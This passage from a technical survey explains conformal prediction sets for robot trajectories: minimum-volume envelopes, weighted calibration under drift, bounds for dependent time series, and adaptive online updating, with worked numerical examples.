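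Gao and colleagues therefore compare their envelope only with the best member of a restricted family. When the outcome is a single number, this family is all unions of k intervals. Their method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α. For independent data, it also guarantees, with high probability, a total length no greater than that of the shortest union of k intervals with slightly higher coverage. This extra coverage shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ as the number n of observations grows, for any distribution. They express the difference as extra coverage rather than extra length because length depends on the scale of the outcome. An extra ten centimeters matters much more for a robot arm than for a truck.

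Restricting the family to unions of k intervals works because a few intervals cannot isolate a thousand separate points. The share of the data inside such a union is therefore close to its true probability, for all such unions at once. The algorithm takes half the data and finds the k intervals with the smallest total length that contain the required share of it. It then grows and shrinks these intervals to build a series of nested sets, and uses the other half to choose one of them.

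In a test with three clusters of very different widths and a coverage target of 80 percent, this method produced a set of total length 3.14, against a theoretical optimum of 3.02. A kernel density estimate, which replaces each observation with a small bump, blurred the narrowest cluster and produced a set of length 4.48. On one simulated prediction task, the average length fell from 1.29 for the best earlier method to 0.45, but on another it fell only from 3.60 to 3.55. The improvement evidently depends on how far the distribution is from smooth.

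The theoretical guarantee requires more than 11,000 observations in each half for α = 0.1 and three intervals, even if the constant the theorem leaves unspecified is as small as one.

### Ellipsoids and other fitted shapes

Trajectories have many dimensions, and the data needed to estimate their density can grow exponentially with the dimension. Most methods instead fit a simple shape. An ellipsoid based on the covariance matrix of the errors accounts for the correlation between steps, which a box ignores. It is the smallest shape for normal errors but can be larger than necessary for skewed ones.

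*Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025), by the same four people who proved the impossibility result, gives a fast algorithm for high dimensions. Finding even an approximately smallest ball is computationally hard, so the algorithm returns an ellipsoid instead. In d dimensions, the ellipsoid's volume is at most about $e^{\sqrt{d}}$ times that of the smallest ball with slightly more than the required coverage, ignoring constants and slowly growing terms. The best earlier guarantee was a factor of about $e^{d/\log d}$.

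For the robot's 120 coordinates, $e^{\sqrt{d}}$ is about 57,000, which corresponds to only 10 percent per dimension. The required amount of data is a bigger obstacle, since it grows as $d^2/\gamma^2$, where γ is the extra coverage of the ball used for comparison. With γ = 0.05, this comes to 5.8 million drives, again ignoring constants. A ball may also be a poor standard of comparison, because errors usually grow over a drive. *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (2025) extends such guarantees to the best ellipsoid, and to other convex sets that are not too elongated.

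Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, take a more practical approach and train a neural network to make the envelope small. Let $y_i$ be an observed outcome with d coordinates and $f(x_i)$ its prediction in situation $x_i$. A matrix Λ stretches and rotates the error, and the p-norm measures its length. With p = 2 the resulting shape is an ellipsoid, a very large p gives a box, and p below 1 gives a star with inward-curving sides. For any choice of these, let s be the smallest size at which the shape contains the required share of the training data. The loss is the logarithm of the volume at that size:

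$$\text{loss} = d\,\log s \;-\; \log\det\Lambda \;+\; \log V_p ,$$

where $V_p$ is the volume of the unit ball in the p-norm. Shrinking the shape without changing its proportions gains nothing, because s grows to compensate. The network can lower the loss only by finding better proportions, a better p or a better prediction. In the full method Λ also depends on the situation, and the loss averages the volume over situations. Calibration on separate data then restores exact coverage.

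In nine real datasets, each tested at 90 and 99 percent coverage, this method had the smallest average volume in 16 of 18 comparisons. The alternatives were a box from quantile regression, an ellipsoid from the overall covariance matrix, and an ellipsoid from the covariance of similar cases. On simulated data with four outputs and skewed noise, this method's size per dimension was 6.00, compared with 6.57 for the overall ellipsoid and 7.63 for the box. The box therefore had about 2.6 times the volume of this method's envelope.

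These experiments used general prediction tasks rather than long trajectories. Training can get stuck in a poor local solution, and aggressively reducing volume may worsen coverage in particular situations, according to the paper. The loss ignores how far away the most extreme fraction α of the training data lies. This protects it against recording errors, but it can also leave a rare route outside the envelope.

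### Bands for whole curves

Many users prefer a band, such as the previous section's scaled tube, because it limits the trajectory at each moment separately. Braun and colleagues credit Lei, Alessandro Rinaldo and Wasserman (2015) with the first conformal framework for outcomes that are whole curves. Jacopo Diquigiovanni, Matteo Fontana and Simone Vantini later made this framework more adaptive.

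Volume as used so far isn't defined for curves in continuous time, because they have infinitely many coordinates. An engineer can instead minimize the area between the upper and lower edges of the band, or its average width, but this favors different shapes than minimizing volume does. In the two-step example, the box with the smallest total width allows errors of 2.27 and 5.27. Its area is 48, slightly more than that of the scaled box, but it is narrower at the second step, where errors tend to be larger.

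A band is easy to plot and to check during a run, but it cannot represent dependence between steps. A trajectory that jumps from one edge to the other every second stays inside the band, even if no real robot could move that way.

### Envelopes with several parts

For the robot at the fountain, the engineer needs a union of shapes. *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates* (Tumu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) divides the prediction errors into clusters and fits a small ellipsoid, box or convex hull to each one. It then combines the shapes into a single score and calibrates that score on episodes not used for clustering or fitting. A planner can handle these simple shapes, but the clustering is heuristic, so their union may not be the smallest possible.

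Another approach draws several possible outcomes from a generative model and puts a ball around each. The score is the distance from the actual outcome to the nearest sample. *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes what happens when the samples miss a route. If the robot goes left or right with equal probability and the model samples both routes equally often, k samples all miss the actual route with probability $2^{-k}$. With three samples this happens 12.5 percent of the time, which is too often for 90 percent coverage, so calibration has to enlarge the balls until they reach from one route to the other. With four samples it happens 6.25 percent of the time, and small balls are enough.

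Zheng and Zhu therefore draw more samples in situations where the outcome is harder to predict. Using records of taxi trips in Porto, they predicted each taxi's position 300 meters further along its route. Their method used two samples on through-roads and up to eight near junctions, averaging five. At the same 90 percent coverage target, its sets were about 37 percent smaller than those from a constant five samples. The sets shrank even on straight roads, because the method applies one calibrated radius everywhere and missed exits at junctions no longer inflated it. However, drawing more samples doesn't help if the model never generates a route the robot takes.

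### What volume leaves out

Switching from meters to centimeters multiplies the volume of every envelope by the same factor, so the smallest one stays the smallest. But a nonlinear change of representation can change which envelope is smallest. Suppose a robot crosses a 45-meter yard at a constant speed between 0.75 and 1.5 meters per second, and the logarithm of its speed is uniformly distributed. Speed and duration are equally correct ways to describe its drives, but the smallest 90 percent set of speeds leaves out the fastest drives, those above 1.4 meters per second, while the smallest 90 percent set of durations leaves out the slowest, those longer than 56 seconds.

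Long horizons make volumes hard to interpret. With 60 independent normal errors of equal size, the smallest 90 percent set is a ball, and the smallest 90 percent box has about 1.4 billion times its volume. Taking the 60th root reduces this to a factor of 1.4 per step. Papers often report such roots for this reason, as Braun and colleagues do.

Even then, the ball is the worse choice for most planners. It allows an error of 8.6 standard deviations at any single step, provided the other errors are small, while the box never allows more than 3.1. A planner that commits to a route in advance has to avoid every position the envelope allows at each step, so the ball, despite its tiny volume, blocks nearly three times as much width as the box. The table for two steps shows a milder version of the same effect.

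For text or tool calls, the size of an envelope can be measured by the number of sequences it contains instead of its volume. This works for short answers from a limited list. For longer outputs, the number grows exponentially with length, and two phrasings of the same answer count as two outcomes. A call that reads a file also counts the same as one that deletes it. Agents that produce long outputs or call tools need scores based on what their actions do, which a later section covers.

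An engineer can choose the envelope's shape by how much it worsens the planner's routes. For each candidate shape, the engineer finds the route that minimizes the planner's objective while avoiding the envelope, averages that minimum over typical tasks, and keeps the shape with the lowest average. At the fountain, splitting the envelope in two opens a gap 8.4 meters wide, which helps only if other vehicles need to pass through it and the fountain doesn't block it. The engineer must choose the shape before calibration, which will change the envelope's size somewhat, so the final average may differ from the minimized one.

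The evaluator cares about missed failures. Tibshirani and colleagues show that, if the space of outcomes has finite volume, an envelope's expected volume is proportional to the probability that it accepts an outcome drawn uniformly at random. Minimizing volume therefore gives the best detector for faults that make the robot's outcomes uniformly random, which few real faults do. If the engineer can describe the likely faults by a density q, then by the same reasoning the envelope should be the region where p/q, rather than p, exceeds a cutoff.

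For example, suppose a worn wheel always pulls the robot to the left, and the robot's sideways error normally has a standard deviation of 10 centimeters. A symmetric envelope with 90 percent coverage detects a shift of 20 centimeters on 64 percent of drives. An envelope that limits only leftward errors detects it on 76 percent, with the same false alarm rate, although its volume is infinite.

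## Calibrating from one long or drifting record

Many engineers never get a batch of exchangeable episodes. The delivery robot's behavior drifts as its tires wear. A robot that circles a warehouse without ever returning to a dock produces a single record in which each lap resembles the one before. In both cases, past data can still help predict the next trajectory, but only under some assumption about how the past and future are related.

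### Why something must be assumed

Suppose an engineer wants coverage of 1 − α whatever distribution the next trajectory comes from. As with coverage at an exact parcel weight, the envelope C must then contain every trajectory y with probability at least 1 − α. The reason is simpler here, because one of the distributions the guarantee has to cover always produces y, whatever the record contains. The expected volume of C is the integral of these probabilities over the space $\mathcal{Y}$ of all trajectories:

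$$E[\mathrm{vol}(C)] = \int_{\mathcal{Y}} P(y \in C)\, dy \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{Y}) .$$

In a yard of 2,000 square meters, the region for the robot's position at a single second would have to average at least 1,800 square meters. An engineer could do just as well without any record.

The engineer therefore has to limit how much the future can differ from the past. One option is to assume that the distribution changes slowly, and another is to assume that it stays the same and that dependence fades with time. (Methods that correct the envelope after every exit avoid both assumptions but only guarantee long-run coverage. The next section covers them.)

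### Giving recent episodes more weight

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) handles drift by weighting the calibration data. The engineer numbers the past drives from 1 to n in time order and, before seeing any scores, gives drive i a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. The new drive has weight 1. Dividing each weight by the total gives $\tilde w_i = w_i/(1 + w_1 + \dots + w_n)$. The threshold is the smallest score q for which the past drives scoring at most q hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. If every weight is 1, this is the usual rank-based threshold.

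Let S be the list of all n + 1 scores in order of time, and $S^i$ the same list with the ith and the last score swapped. Then

$$P(\text{next trajectory stays inside}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\, d_{TV}(S, S^i),$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. If the drives are exchangeable, every distance is zero, so the weights do not reduce the guaranteed coverage.

The proof swaps the new drive's score with the score at a random position in the list, chosen with probability equal to that position's share of the weight. A position is extreme if its score exceeds the list's weighted 1 − α quantile, so the extreme positions hold at most α of the weight. If the new drive exits the envelope, the chosen position is extreme in the swapped list, because no past drive weighs more than the new one. In the original list, the chosen position is extreme with probability at most α.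 Swapping position i changes the probability that it is extreme by at most $d_{TV}(S, S^i)$, and averaging over the positions gives the bound.

For independent drives, $d_{TV}(S, S^i)$ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of drive i and the new drive. Suppose this distance grows by at most ε with each drive further back, and the weights shrink from ρ for the latest drive to ρ² for the one before it, and so on. Barber and colleagues show that the loss of coverage is then at most 2ε/(1 − ρ).

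With ε = 0.0001, the distributions of two drives 100 apart differ by at most 0.01. The effective number of drives is the number of equally weighted drives, including the new one, that would give about as stable a threshold. For this ε, a long record and α = 0.1, three choices of ρ compare as follows.

| ρ | Effective number of drives | Largest possible loss of coverage | Standard deviation of coverage between records |
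|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 99 | 0.01 | about 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 0.2 | about 0.007 |

With ρ = 0.999, the threshold is stable but may be badly out of date. With ρ below 0.9, less than 90 percent of the weight falls on past drives, so the envelope is trivial.

Equal weights on the last 198 drives give the same effective number as geometric weights with ρ = 0.99, and the same bound on the loss unless there was an abrupt change, such as a software update. If the update happened 100 drives ago, the loss is at most 0.37 with geometric weights and 0.49 with the 198-drive window. Once 198 drives have passed since the update, the window's loss is zero, while the geometric bound is still 0.14. An engineer who knows the date of the update should give all earlier drives zero weight.

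Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023) give a separate argument for geometric weights in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*. They choose weights by minimizing the bound on the loss while rewarding high-entropy, or spread-out, weights. When drift is steady, the resulting weights are geometric. They also extend the bound from exits to any bounded loss that never increases as the envelope grows, such as the share of the 60 seconds that the robot spends outside the tube.

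In a simulation by Barber and colleagues with 2,000 steadily drifting data points, ordinary conformal prediction covered 83.8 percent of outcomes against a target of 90 percent. Weighting recent data more heavily (ρ = 0.99) raised coverage to 88.8 percent but made the intervals 15 percent wider. Fitting the predictor with the same weights as well raised coverage to 90.7 percent and made the intervals about 8 percent narrower than those of the ordinary method. So updating the predicted path as well as the threshold is worthwhile.

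The experiment on real data used electricity transfers between two Australian states. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2 percent of the outcomes, and weighting both the calibration and the predictor raised this to 89.3 percent. The ordinary method covered 89.9 percent on a randomly shuffled copy of the same data, which confirms that the order of the data caused the lower coverage.

An engineer using this method never learns ε, because each drive happens once and the record contains only one sample from each of the slowly changing distributions. Barber and colleagues point out that choosing sensible weights requires only a qualitative idea of the drift, but a numerical guarantee requires quantifying it. The loss is also added to α regardless of how small α is. A loss of 0.02 is tolerable at α = 0.1, but at α = 0.01 it could triple the exit probability.

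The bound depends only on the scores, so if falling leaves change the robot's camera images but not how closely it follows its path, they don't weaken the coverage guarantee.

*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) sharpens the bound for independent scores. If the calibration scores share one distribution and the new score has another, the coverage loss is at most the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two, which is the largest gap between their distribution functions. This holds because the threshold does not depend on the new score, and at any fixed threshold, coverage under the two distributions differs by at most this gap. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance never exceeds the total variation distance, and the new bound also removes the swap bound's factor of two. If last night's update changed the score's distribution by a total variation distance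 of 0.02, the swap bound allows a loss of almost 0.04 and the new bound at most 0.02.

### When neighboring observations depend on each other

The swap bound is of little use for the warehouse robot. Suppose its wheels slip more when the floor is dusty, and dust builds up and clears over many laps, so the scores rise and fall gradually. Swapping the scores of laps 500 and 1,001 will often put a high score in the middle of a run of low ones. Someone who saw the list could usually tell that two scores had been swapped, so the total variation distance is close to 1. The same is true for nearly every lap, so the bound on the loss is also close to 1, even if the actual coverage is fine.

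Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, solve this problem by moving whole blocks of observations instead of single points. Suppose there are ten observations, $Z_1$ to $Z_{10}$, and $Z_{10}$ is the new one. Deleting $Z_3$ to $Z_7$ leaves $(Z_1, Z_2, Z_8, Z_9, Z_{10})$. Deleting $Z_4$ to $Z_8$ instead and putting the later block first gives $(Z_9, Z_{10}, Z_1, Z_2, Z_3)$. Both lists are a block of two followed by a block of three, but the first ends with the new observation and the second with an old one. The switch coefficient is the total variation distance between the distributions of two such lists, averaged over which observation comes last in the second list.

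The observations inside each block keep their neighbors, and the deleted gap separates the blocks. If dependence fades across the gap, both lists are close to a pair of independent blocks, so the switch coefficient is small. But deleting τ scores can shift the new score's rank by up to τ places. In total, coverage falls by at most τ divided by the number of scores, plus the switch coefficient.

To put a number on the switch coefficient, the engineer can assume that the record is stationary, meaning that the joint distribution of a stretch does not depend on when the stretch begins, and that it is mixing, meaning that distant parts are nearly independent. Barber and Pananjady then show that ordinary split conformal prediction, with no modification, has a coverage of at least

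$$1-\alpha-\left(\frac{\tau+L}{n-L+1}+2\beta(\tau)\right).$$

Here n is the number of past observations, and L is the number of preceding observations that the predictor uses for each forecast. The gap length τ appears only in the analysis, so the bound holds for whichever τ makes the loss smallest. The mixing coefficient β(τ) measures the dependence that remains across a gap of τ observations. It is the total variation distance between the record with the gap cut out and a pair of independently generated blocks, taken at the gap position where this distance is largest. The bound includes a factor of two because each of the two rearranged lists may differ from a pair of independent blocks by up to β(τ).

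Suppose the engineer has 1,000 laps, about 17 hours of driving, and predicts the same path for every lap, so L = 0. If β(20) = 0.005, the loss is at most

$$\frac{20}{1001}+2\times 0.005\approx 0.03,$$

and an envelope calibrated for 90 percent covers the next lap with probability at least 0.87. A predictor that also uses the previous lap adds only about 0.001 to the loss. An earlier bound by Roberto Oliveira and colleagues (2024) has the square root of τ/n in place of τ/n. It would allow a loss of about 0.15, even ignoring logarithmic factors.

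This calculation assumes that the predicted path came from separate data. If the engineer fits it on an earlier part of the same record, the first calibration laps depend on the fitting data, and the bound must include a second gap. With 1,000 calibration laps and both gaps at 20, the loss is at most about 0.042.

Barber and Pananjady also simulated a moving average, in which each error is the sum of the latest t + 1 terms of a series of independent normal random numbers. The predictions differed from the outcomes only by this error. Coverage was 90 percent for t = 0, when the errors are independent, and the shortfall for larger t looked roughly proportional to t/n. This matches the theory, because errors with at least t others between them share no terms, so β(t) = 0 and the loss of coverage is at most t/(n + 1).

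A better proof could not remove most of the remaining loss under these assumptions. If the observations can take infinitely many values and (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, then for any b between 0 and 1, some stationary series has a bound on the loss of at most b but an actual loss of at least b(1 − α)/4. For α = 0.1, the bound is therefore at most about 4.4 times too large in the worst case. If no two scores are equal, coverage also can't exceed the target by more than about this bound.

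All these probabilities average over possible records, including the most recent part of each. In the moving average with t = 20, about three in four exits are followed by another at the next step, so an operator who has just seen an exit should not expect 87 percent coverage on the next lap.

A predictor that captures the dependence reduces this problem. Suppose the robot drifts off its path gradually and the predictor uses the robot's last known position. The positions are still strongly dependent, but the prediction errors may be almost independent, and only the errors affect the bound.

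### Methods designed for time series

Several methods modify conformal prediction for dependent data, mostly to get narrower intervals or coverage that is correct at each moment.

| Method | Main assumptions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | Stationary, mixing record | 1 − α minus an explicit loss |
| Fixed weights | Small swap distances for heavily weighted data | 1 − α minus an explicit loss |
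| Block permutations | Blocks of the record are nearly exchangeable | Approximately 1 − α |
| EnbPI | Mixing scores and a predictor that converges to the truth | Approximately 1 − α |
| SPCI | A regression that predicts the scores' quantiles well | As accurate as the predicted quantiles |
| Kernel weighting | Stationary, mixing scores with smooth distributions | 1 − α in each situation, as the record grows without limit |
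| Leave-a-window-out | Stationary, mixing record and a stable predictor | 1 − α minus an explicit but large loss |

The block permutations, which Victor Chernozhukov, Kaspar Wüthrich and Yinchu Zhu proposed in 2018, rearrange blocks of the record instead of single observations and so preserve the dependence within each block. EnbPI, by Chen Xu and Yao Xie, uses an ensemble of predictors. Barber and Pananjady object that its guarantee requires a predictor that converges to the truth, which a user of black-box models may not have. An engineer who could rely on having one would also have less need for a distribution-free method.

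SPCI, also by Xu and Xie, predicts the quantiles of the next score from the latest ones. If the robot's last few laps were erratic, it can widen the envelope for the next lap. *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (Lee, Xu and Xie, 2024) does this with a kernel, a function that gives more weight to more similar cases. The method compares the latest w errors with every earlier run of w errors in the record, then weights the error that followed each run by how closely that run resembles the latest one. The weighted quantiles of these errors determine the next interval.

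These weights depend on the data, unlike the fixed weights, so the swap bound does not apply to them directly. Lee and colleagues prove a bound for finite records, but it depends on how far their weights are from ideal ones. Computing the ideal weights would require the joint density of the scores in every possible order, so no one can evaluate the bound.

Their main guarantee is that coverage in each situation approaches 1 − α as the record grows. The first section's impossibility result does not rule this out, because they assume that the distribution of the next error changes smoothly with the preceding ones. But convergence can be slow. With the usual choice of kernel width, the main error term shrinks like $n^{-2/(w+4)}$, so for runs of $w = 10$ errors, halving it takes 128 times as much data.

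In experiments with a 90 percent target, the method covered 90 percent of outcomes for electricity use and solar radiation, and 91 percent for wind speed. Its intervals were the narrowest of all methods with coverage near the target. For solar radiation, the average width was 48.8, compared with 84.2 for SPCI, 106 for EnbPI and 142 for ordinary split conformal prediction. The wind result is limited evidence because the test set had only about 134 dependent outcomes, a fifth of a one-week record at 15-minute intervals.

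Split conformal prediction also fits the predictor on only part of the data, which is a drawback when the record is short. The jackknife avoids this by refitting the predictor once for each observation, with that observation left out, and calibrating on the resulting errors. *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) shows that the jackknife can fail badly on time series. When the engineer leaves out lap 500, the predictor is still fitted on laps 499 and 501, but when it predicts lap 1,001, it has no data from lap 1,002. Predicting a left-out lap is therefore easier than predicting a future one, so the calibration errors are too small.

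The leave-a-window-out method also omits the τ observations that follow the one it predicts. Jiang and colleagues tested it with five kinds of predictor on 200 observations of a moving average with 50 coordinates, using a window of five. Coverage was close to 90 percent for all five predictors, while the plain jackknife fell short for several. Split conformal prediction also reached about 90 percent, but its regions were noticeably larger.

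The theory behind the method is much weaker than these results. For a stable predictor on a stationary, mixing record, the guaranteed coverage is

$$1-\alpha-5\sqrt{\nu+\frac{2\tau+2}{n}+2\beta(\tau)},$$

where ν is the probability that leaving out a random block changes the new score by more than a tolerance t. The threshold must also increase by 3t. For the warehouse robot's 1,000 laps, with τ = 20 and β(20) = 0.005, the loss term is 1.14 even if ν = 0, so the guarantee is empty. Getting it down to 0.03 would take over a million laps, even with no dependence across the gap. An engineer who needs a provable number from a record of ordinary length should use split conformal prediction and accept the wider envelope.

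### How much one log can establish

The explicit guarantees for dependent data require a value for β(τ), and we can't get one from the record without further assumptions. Suppose the warehouse robot has a loose cable that makes it switch between a normal and a sluggish state, on average once every 10,000 laps. In the long run it is equally likely to be in either state, and within each state its laps are independent. About 90 percent of 1,000-lap records contain no switch, and such a record looks just like one from a robot whose laps are all independent. Yet β(20) is close to 0.5, which makes the bound useless, because a robot that was sluggish before a 20-lap gap is almost certainly still sluggish after it.

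Average coverage will fall much less than that, because laps within one state are exchangeable and only a recent switch lowers coverage. But the engineer cannot learn this from a record that contains no switch, either. If sluggish laps have much larger errors, a tube calibrated on normal laps will fail on most laps after the switch until someone recalibrates it.

Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the window from domain knowledge, from validation over several lengths, or from autocorrelations, the correlations between observations a given time apart. Autocorrelations can show that a proposed gap is too short but not that it is long enough, because they measure only linear dependence and miss anything that changes more slowly than the record is long. Stronger assumptions would help. For example, if the robot's behavior followed a Markov chain with a few known states, the engineer could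 estimate the transition probabilities, but only for states that appear often enough in the record.

Even a correct gap may leave little data. With a gap of 20, the 1,000 laps contain only 48 that are far enough apart to be nearly independent. If the laps between them added no information, coverage would vary from one record to the next with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, compared with 1 point for 1,000 independent laps. To keep the first term of the loss in the guarantee below 0.01, the record also has to be about 100 times as long as the gap. If the robot's behavior depends on the weather and a spell of weather lasts a week, the record has to cover about two years.

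To get many separate test problems from single long series, Jiang and colleagues cut each series into chunks and left 48 time steps between them. With these gaps, two years of hourly traffic data provide fewer than 120 chunks of 100 observations. For solar power measured every ten minutes, 48 steps are only eight hours, so chunks on either side of a gap may share the same weather.

Drift makes the shortage worse because older data become less relevant. If wear on the warehouse robot limits the engineer to the last 198 laps, a gap of 20 alone allows a coverage loss of about 0.10, which at α = 0.1 would double the exit probability to about 0.2. Weighting recent laps more heavily cannot remove the conflict between using recent data and having enough of it, because the weighting also reduces the effective length of the record.

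## Adjusting the envelope during operation

An engineer who doesn't know how fast a robot's behavior drifts can still check after each drive whether the robot left the envelope, and adjust the envelope accordingly. Adaptive conformal inference (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) works this way, but it guarantees coverage only in the long run.

### The update rule

The method replaces the fixed miscoverage level α with a working level $\alpha_t$ that changes from round to round. For now, a round is one drive. Before drive t, the engineer sets the threshold from past scores as usual, but at level $\alpha_t$. After the drive, the engineer computes

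$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the drive left the envelope and 0 if it stayed inside, and γ is a positive step size. A lower working level gives a wider envelope. Below 0 the envelope is trivial, and above 1 it is empty.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each drive that stays inside the envelope raises the level by 0.0005, and each exit lowers it by 0.0045, so nine drives inside balance one exit. If the engineer takes every threshold from the same 999 past scores, five drives might go as follows.

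| Drive | Working level | Rank of the threshold | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 900 | inside | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | 900 | inside | 0.1010 |
| 3 | 0.1010 | 899 | exit | 0.0965 |
| 4 | 0.0965 | 904 | exit | 0.0920 |
| 5 | 0.0920 | 908 | inside | 0.0925 |

In practice, the engineer would also add each new score to the record and refit the predicted path from time to time, and the guarantee would still hold.

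### Why the exit rate approaches α

The proof uses only arithmetic. The first step is to show that the working level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update changes the level by less than γ, so a level between 0 and 1 cannot leave this range in one update. If the level is below 0, the envelope includes everything, so the next drive cannot exit and the level rises. If it is above 1, the envelope is empty, so the next drive must exit and the level falls.

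Second, adding up the first T updates gives $\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{T\gamma}.$$

Since $\alpha_{T+1}$ lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the average exit rate differs from α by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

For γ = 0.005 and a starting value of 0.1, this bound is 0.18 after 1,000 drives (50 days at 20 drives a day) and 0.018 after 10,000 drives (500 days).

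The bound of 0.18 looks too loose to be useful for a target of 0.1, mostly because it also covers having too few exits. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) gives separate bounds for too many and too few exits. The exit rate can exceed α by at most $(\alpha_1+\gamma)/(T\gamma)$, which is 0.021 after 1,000 drives. Equivalently, after any number of drives, the total number of exits exceeds 10 percent of the drives by at most 21.

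The envelope may still be much too wide for a long time. When Dixit and colleagues predicted the motion of a double pendulum with a target exit rate of 10 percent, the actual rates for its four coordinates were between 0.9 and 2.4 percent.

### What the average leaves open

The bound holds for every sequence of trajectories, including sequences produced by an agent that reacts to the envelope. Lindemann and colleagues' earlier planner relied on the assumption that the car doesn't change how pedestrians walk, but this method doesn't need that assumption.

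The bound is this general only because the rule can always fall back on the trivial envelope, which the robot cannot leave. If someone steers the robot out of every other envelope, the working level falls to about 0 and stays there, because each exit makes the envelope trivial for roughly the next nine drives. The long-run exit rate is still 10 percent, but the planner almost never gets a usable tube.

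Exits can also cluster. From a level of 0.1, the robot can leave the envelope on 23 drives in a row before the envelope becomes trivial. A calm period makes longer runs possible. If the record contains many large scores from a hard winter, the robot might stay inside the envelope on all of its next 500 drives in spring, which would raise the level to 0.35. The next winter could then begin with 78 consecutive exits. The average exit rate would stay within its bound, even though the envelope would be failing at the worst time for a planner.

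The bound shrinks as γ grows, so it can be tight even for bad settings. With γ = 10 and a starting level of 0.1, it is only 0.0011 after 1,000 drives. But with these settings the level rises by 1 after each drive that stays inside the envelope and falls by 9 after each exit, so only one drive in ten gets an envelope that is neither trivial nor empty.

### Choosing the step size

With a large step γ, the envelope adjusts quickly but fluctuates more. Suppose drives are independent and calibration is exact, so that a working level of 0.08, for example, gives an exit probability of 0.08. If the level starts too high or too low, the error shrinks by about two thirds, on average, in 1/γ drives, which is 200 drives for γ = 0.005 and 20 for γ = 0.05. In the long run, the current envelope's coverage varies around 90 percent with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points for the smaller step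 and 5 for the larger one.

The best step depends on the drift. Let Δ be the average change, from one round to the next, in the level that would give an exit probability of exactly α. In a model where a hidden state of the environment drives the data, Gibbs and Candès bound the mean squared difference between the actual exit probability and α. In the ideal case the bound is

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Delta+\frac{\gamma}{2},$$

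which is smallest near $\gamma=\sqrt{2\Delta}$. If the right level moves by 0.0001 per drive, the best step is about 0.014. The engineer doesn't know Δ, however, and the bound is loose. With γ = 0.005 and no drift at all, it allows a typical error of 5 percentage points, compared with the 1.5 calculated above.

Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They refitted a standard volatility model on the last 1,250 trading days and scored each forecast by its relative error. They measured coverage over 500-day windows against a target of 90 percent. For the four stocks they present in detail, the adaptive method's coverage varied no more than it would have if exits were independent with probability 0.1. The coverage of a method with a fixed level strayed far from 90 percent. They chose these four because the fixed level clearly failed on them, so the usual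 benefit is probably smaller, though the adaptive method did well on all 12.

Coverage averaged over 500 days can also obscure a short run of failures, since ten exits in a row lower it by only two percentage points. Coverage varied much more when the score used absolute errors instead of relative ones, because the typical size of an error changed with the market. A larger step reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

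### Running several step sizes at once

No single step size suits a robot whose behavior is stable for months and then changes abruptly. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) run eight copies of the method with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128 and use a weighted average of their working levels.

The weights depend on how well each copy has done recently. After each drive, the engineer finds the level at which the envelope's edge would have passed through the observed trajectory. A copy whose level was higher, so that its envelope was too narrow, has a loss of 1 − α times the difference between the two levels. A copy whose envelope was too wide has a loss of α times the difference. Each copy's weight shrinks exponentially with its loss, but every copy also receives a small share of the total weight after each drive, so one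 that has done badly can recover quickly.

In a simulation where the jumps were small, then large, then small again, this method raised its average step size when the jumps grew and lowered it when they shrank. An earlier method by Margaux Zaffran and colleagues, which weights all past losses equally, was slow to raise its step size and never lowered it again. The earlier method did slightly better when there was no drift.

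The weighting weakens the long-run guarantee. The exit rate provably converges to α only if two further parameters shrink to zero, and shrinking them makes the method adapt more slowly. Gibbs and Candès recommend keeping them constant or nearly constant, and report that the resulting bias was too small to matter in their examples.

### Guarantees over shorter windows

An operator may want good performance in every week, not only over a year. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) measure this with regret in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*. They use the same kind of loss as above, but apply it to the threshold. The loss is 1 − α times the distance by which the threshold was too small if a drive exits the envelope, and α times the distance by which it was too large if the drive stays inside. Regret is the total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold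 in hindsight. The rule from the first section that alternates between trivial and empty envelopes has high regret, so a bound on regret excludes it.

Their method starts a new copy of the update rule in every round and gives each copy a limited lifetime. Some copies last only a few rounds and others much longer, so there are always some that old data barely affect. If D is the largest possible score, the regret over every window of k rounds out of T is at most

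$$15D\sqrt{k(\log T+1)} .$$

This is close to the best possible growth rate, but the constant is large. For 10,000 drives, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss in any window shorter than about 2,800 drives, or 140 days, so it guarantees nothing about a single week.

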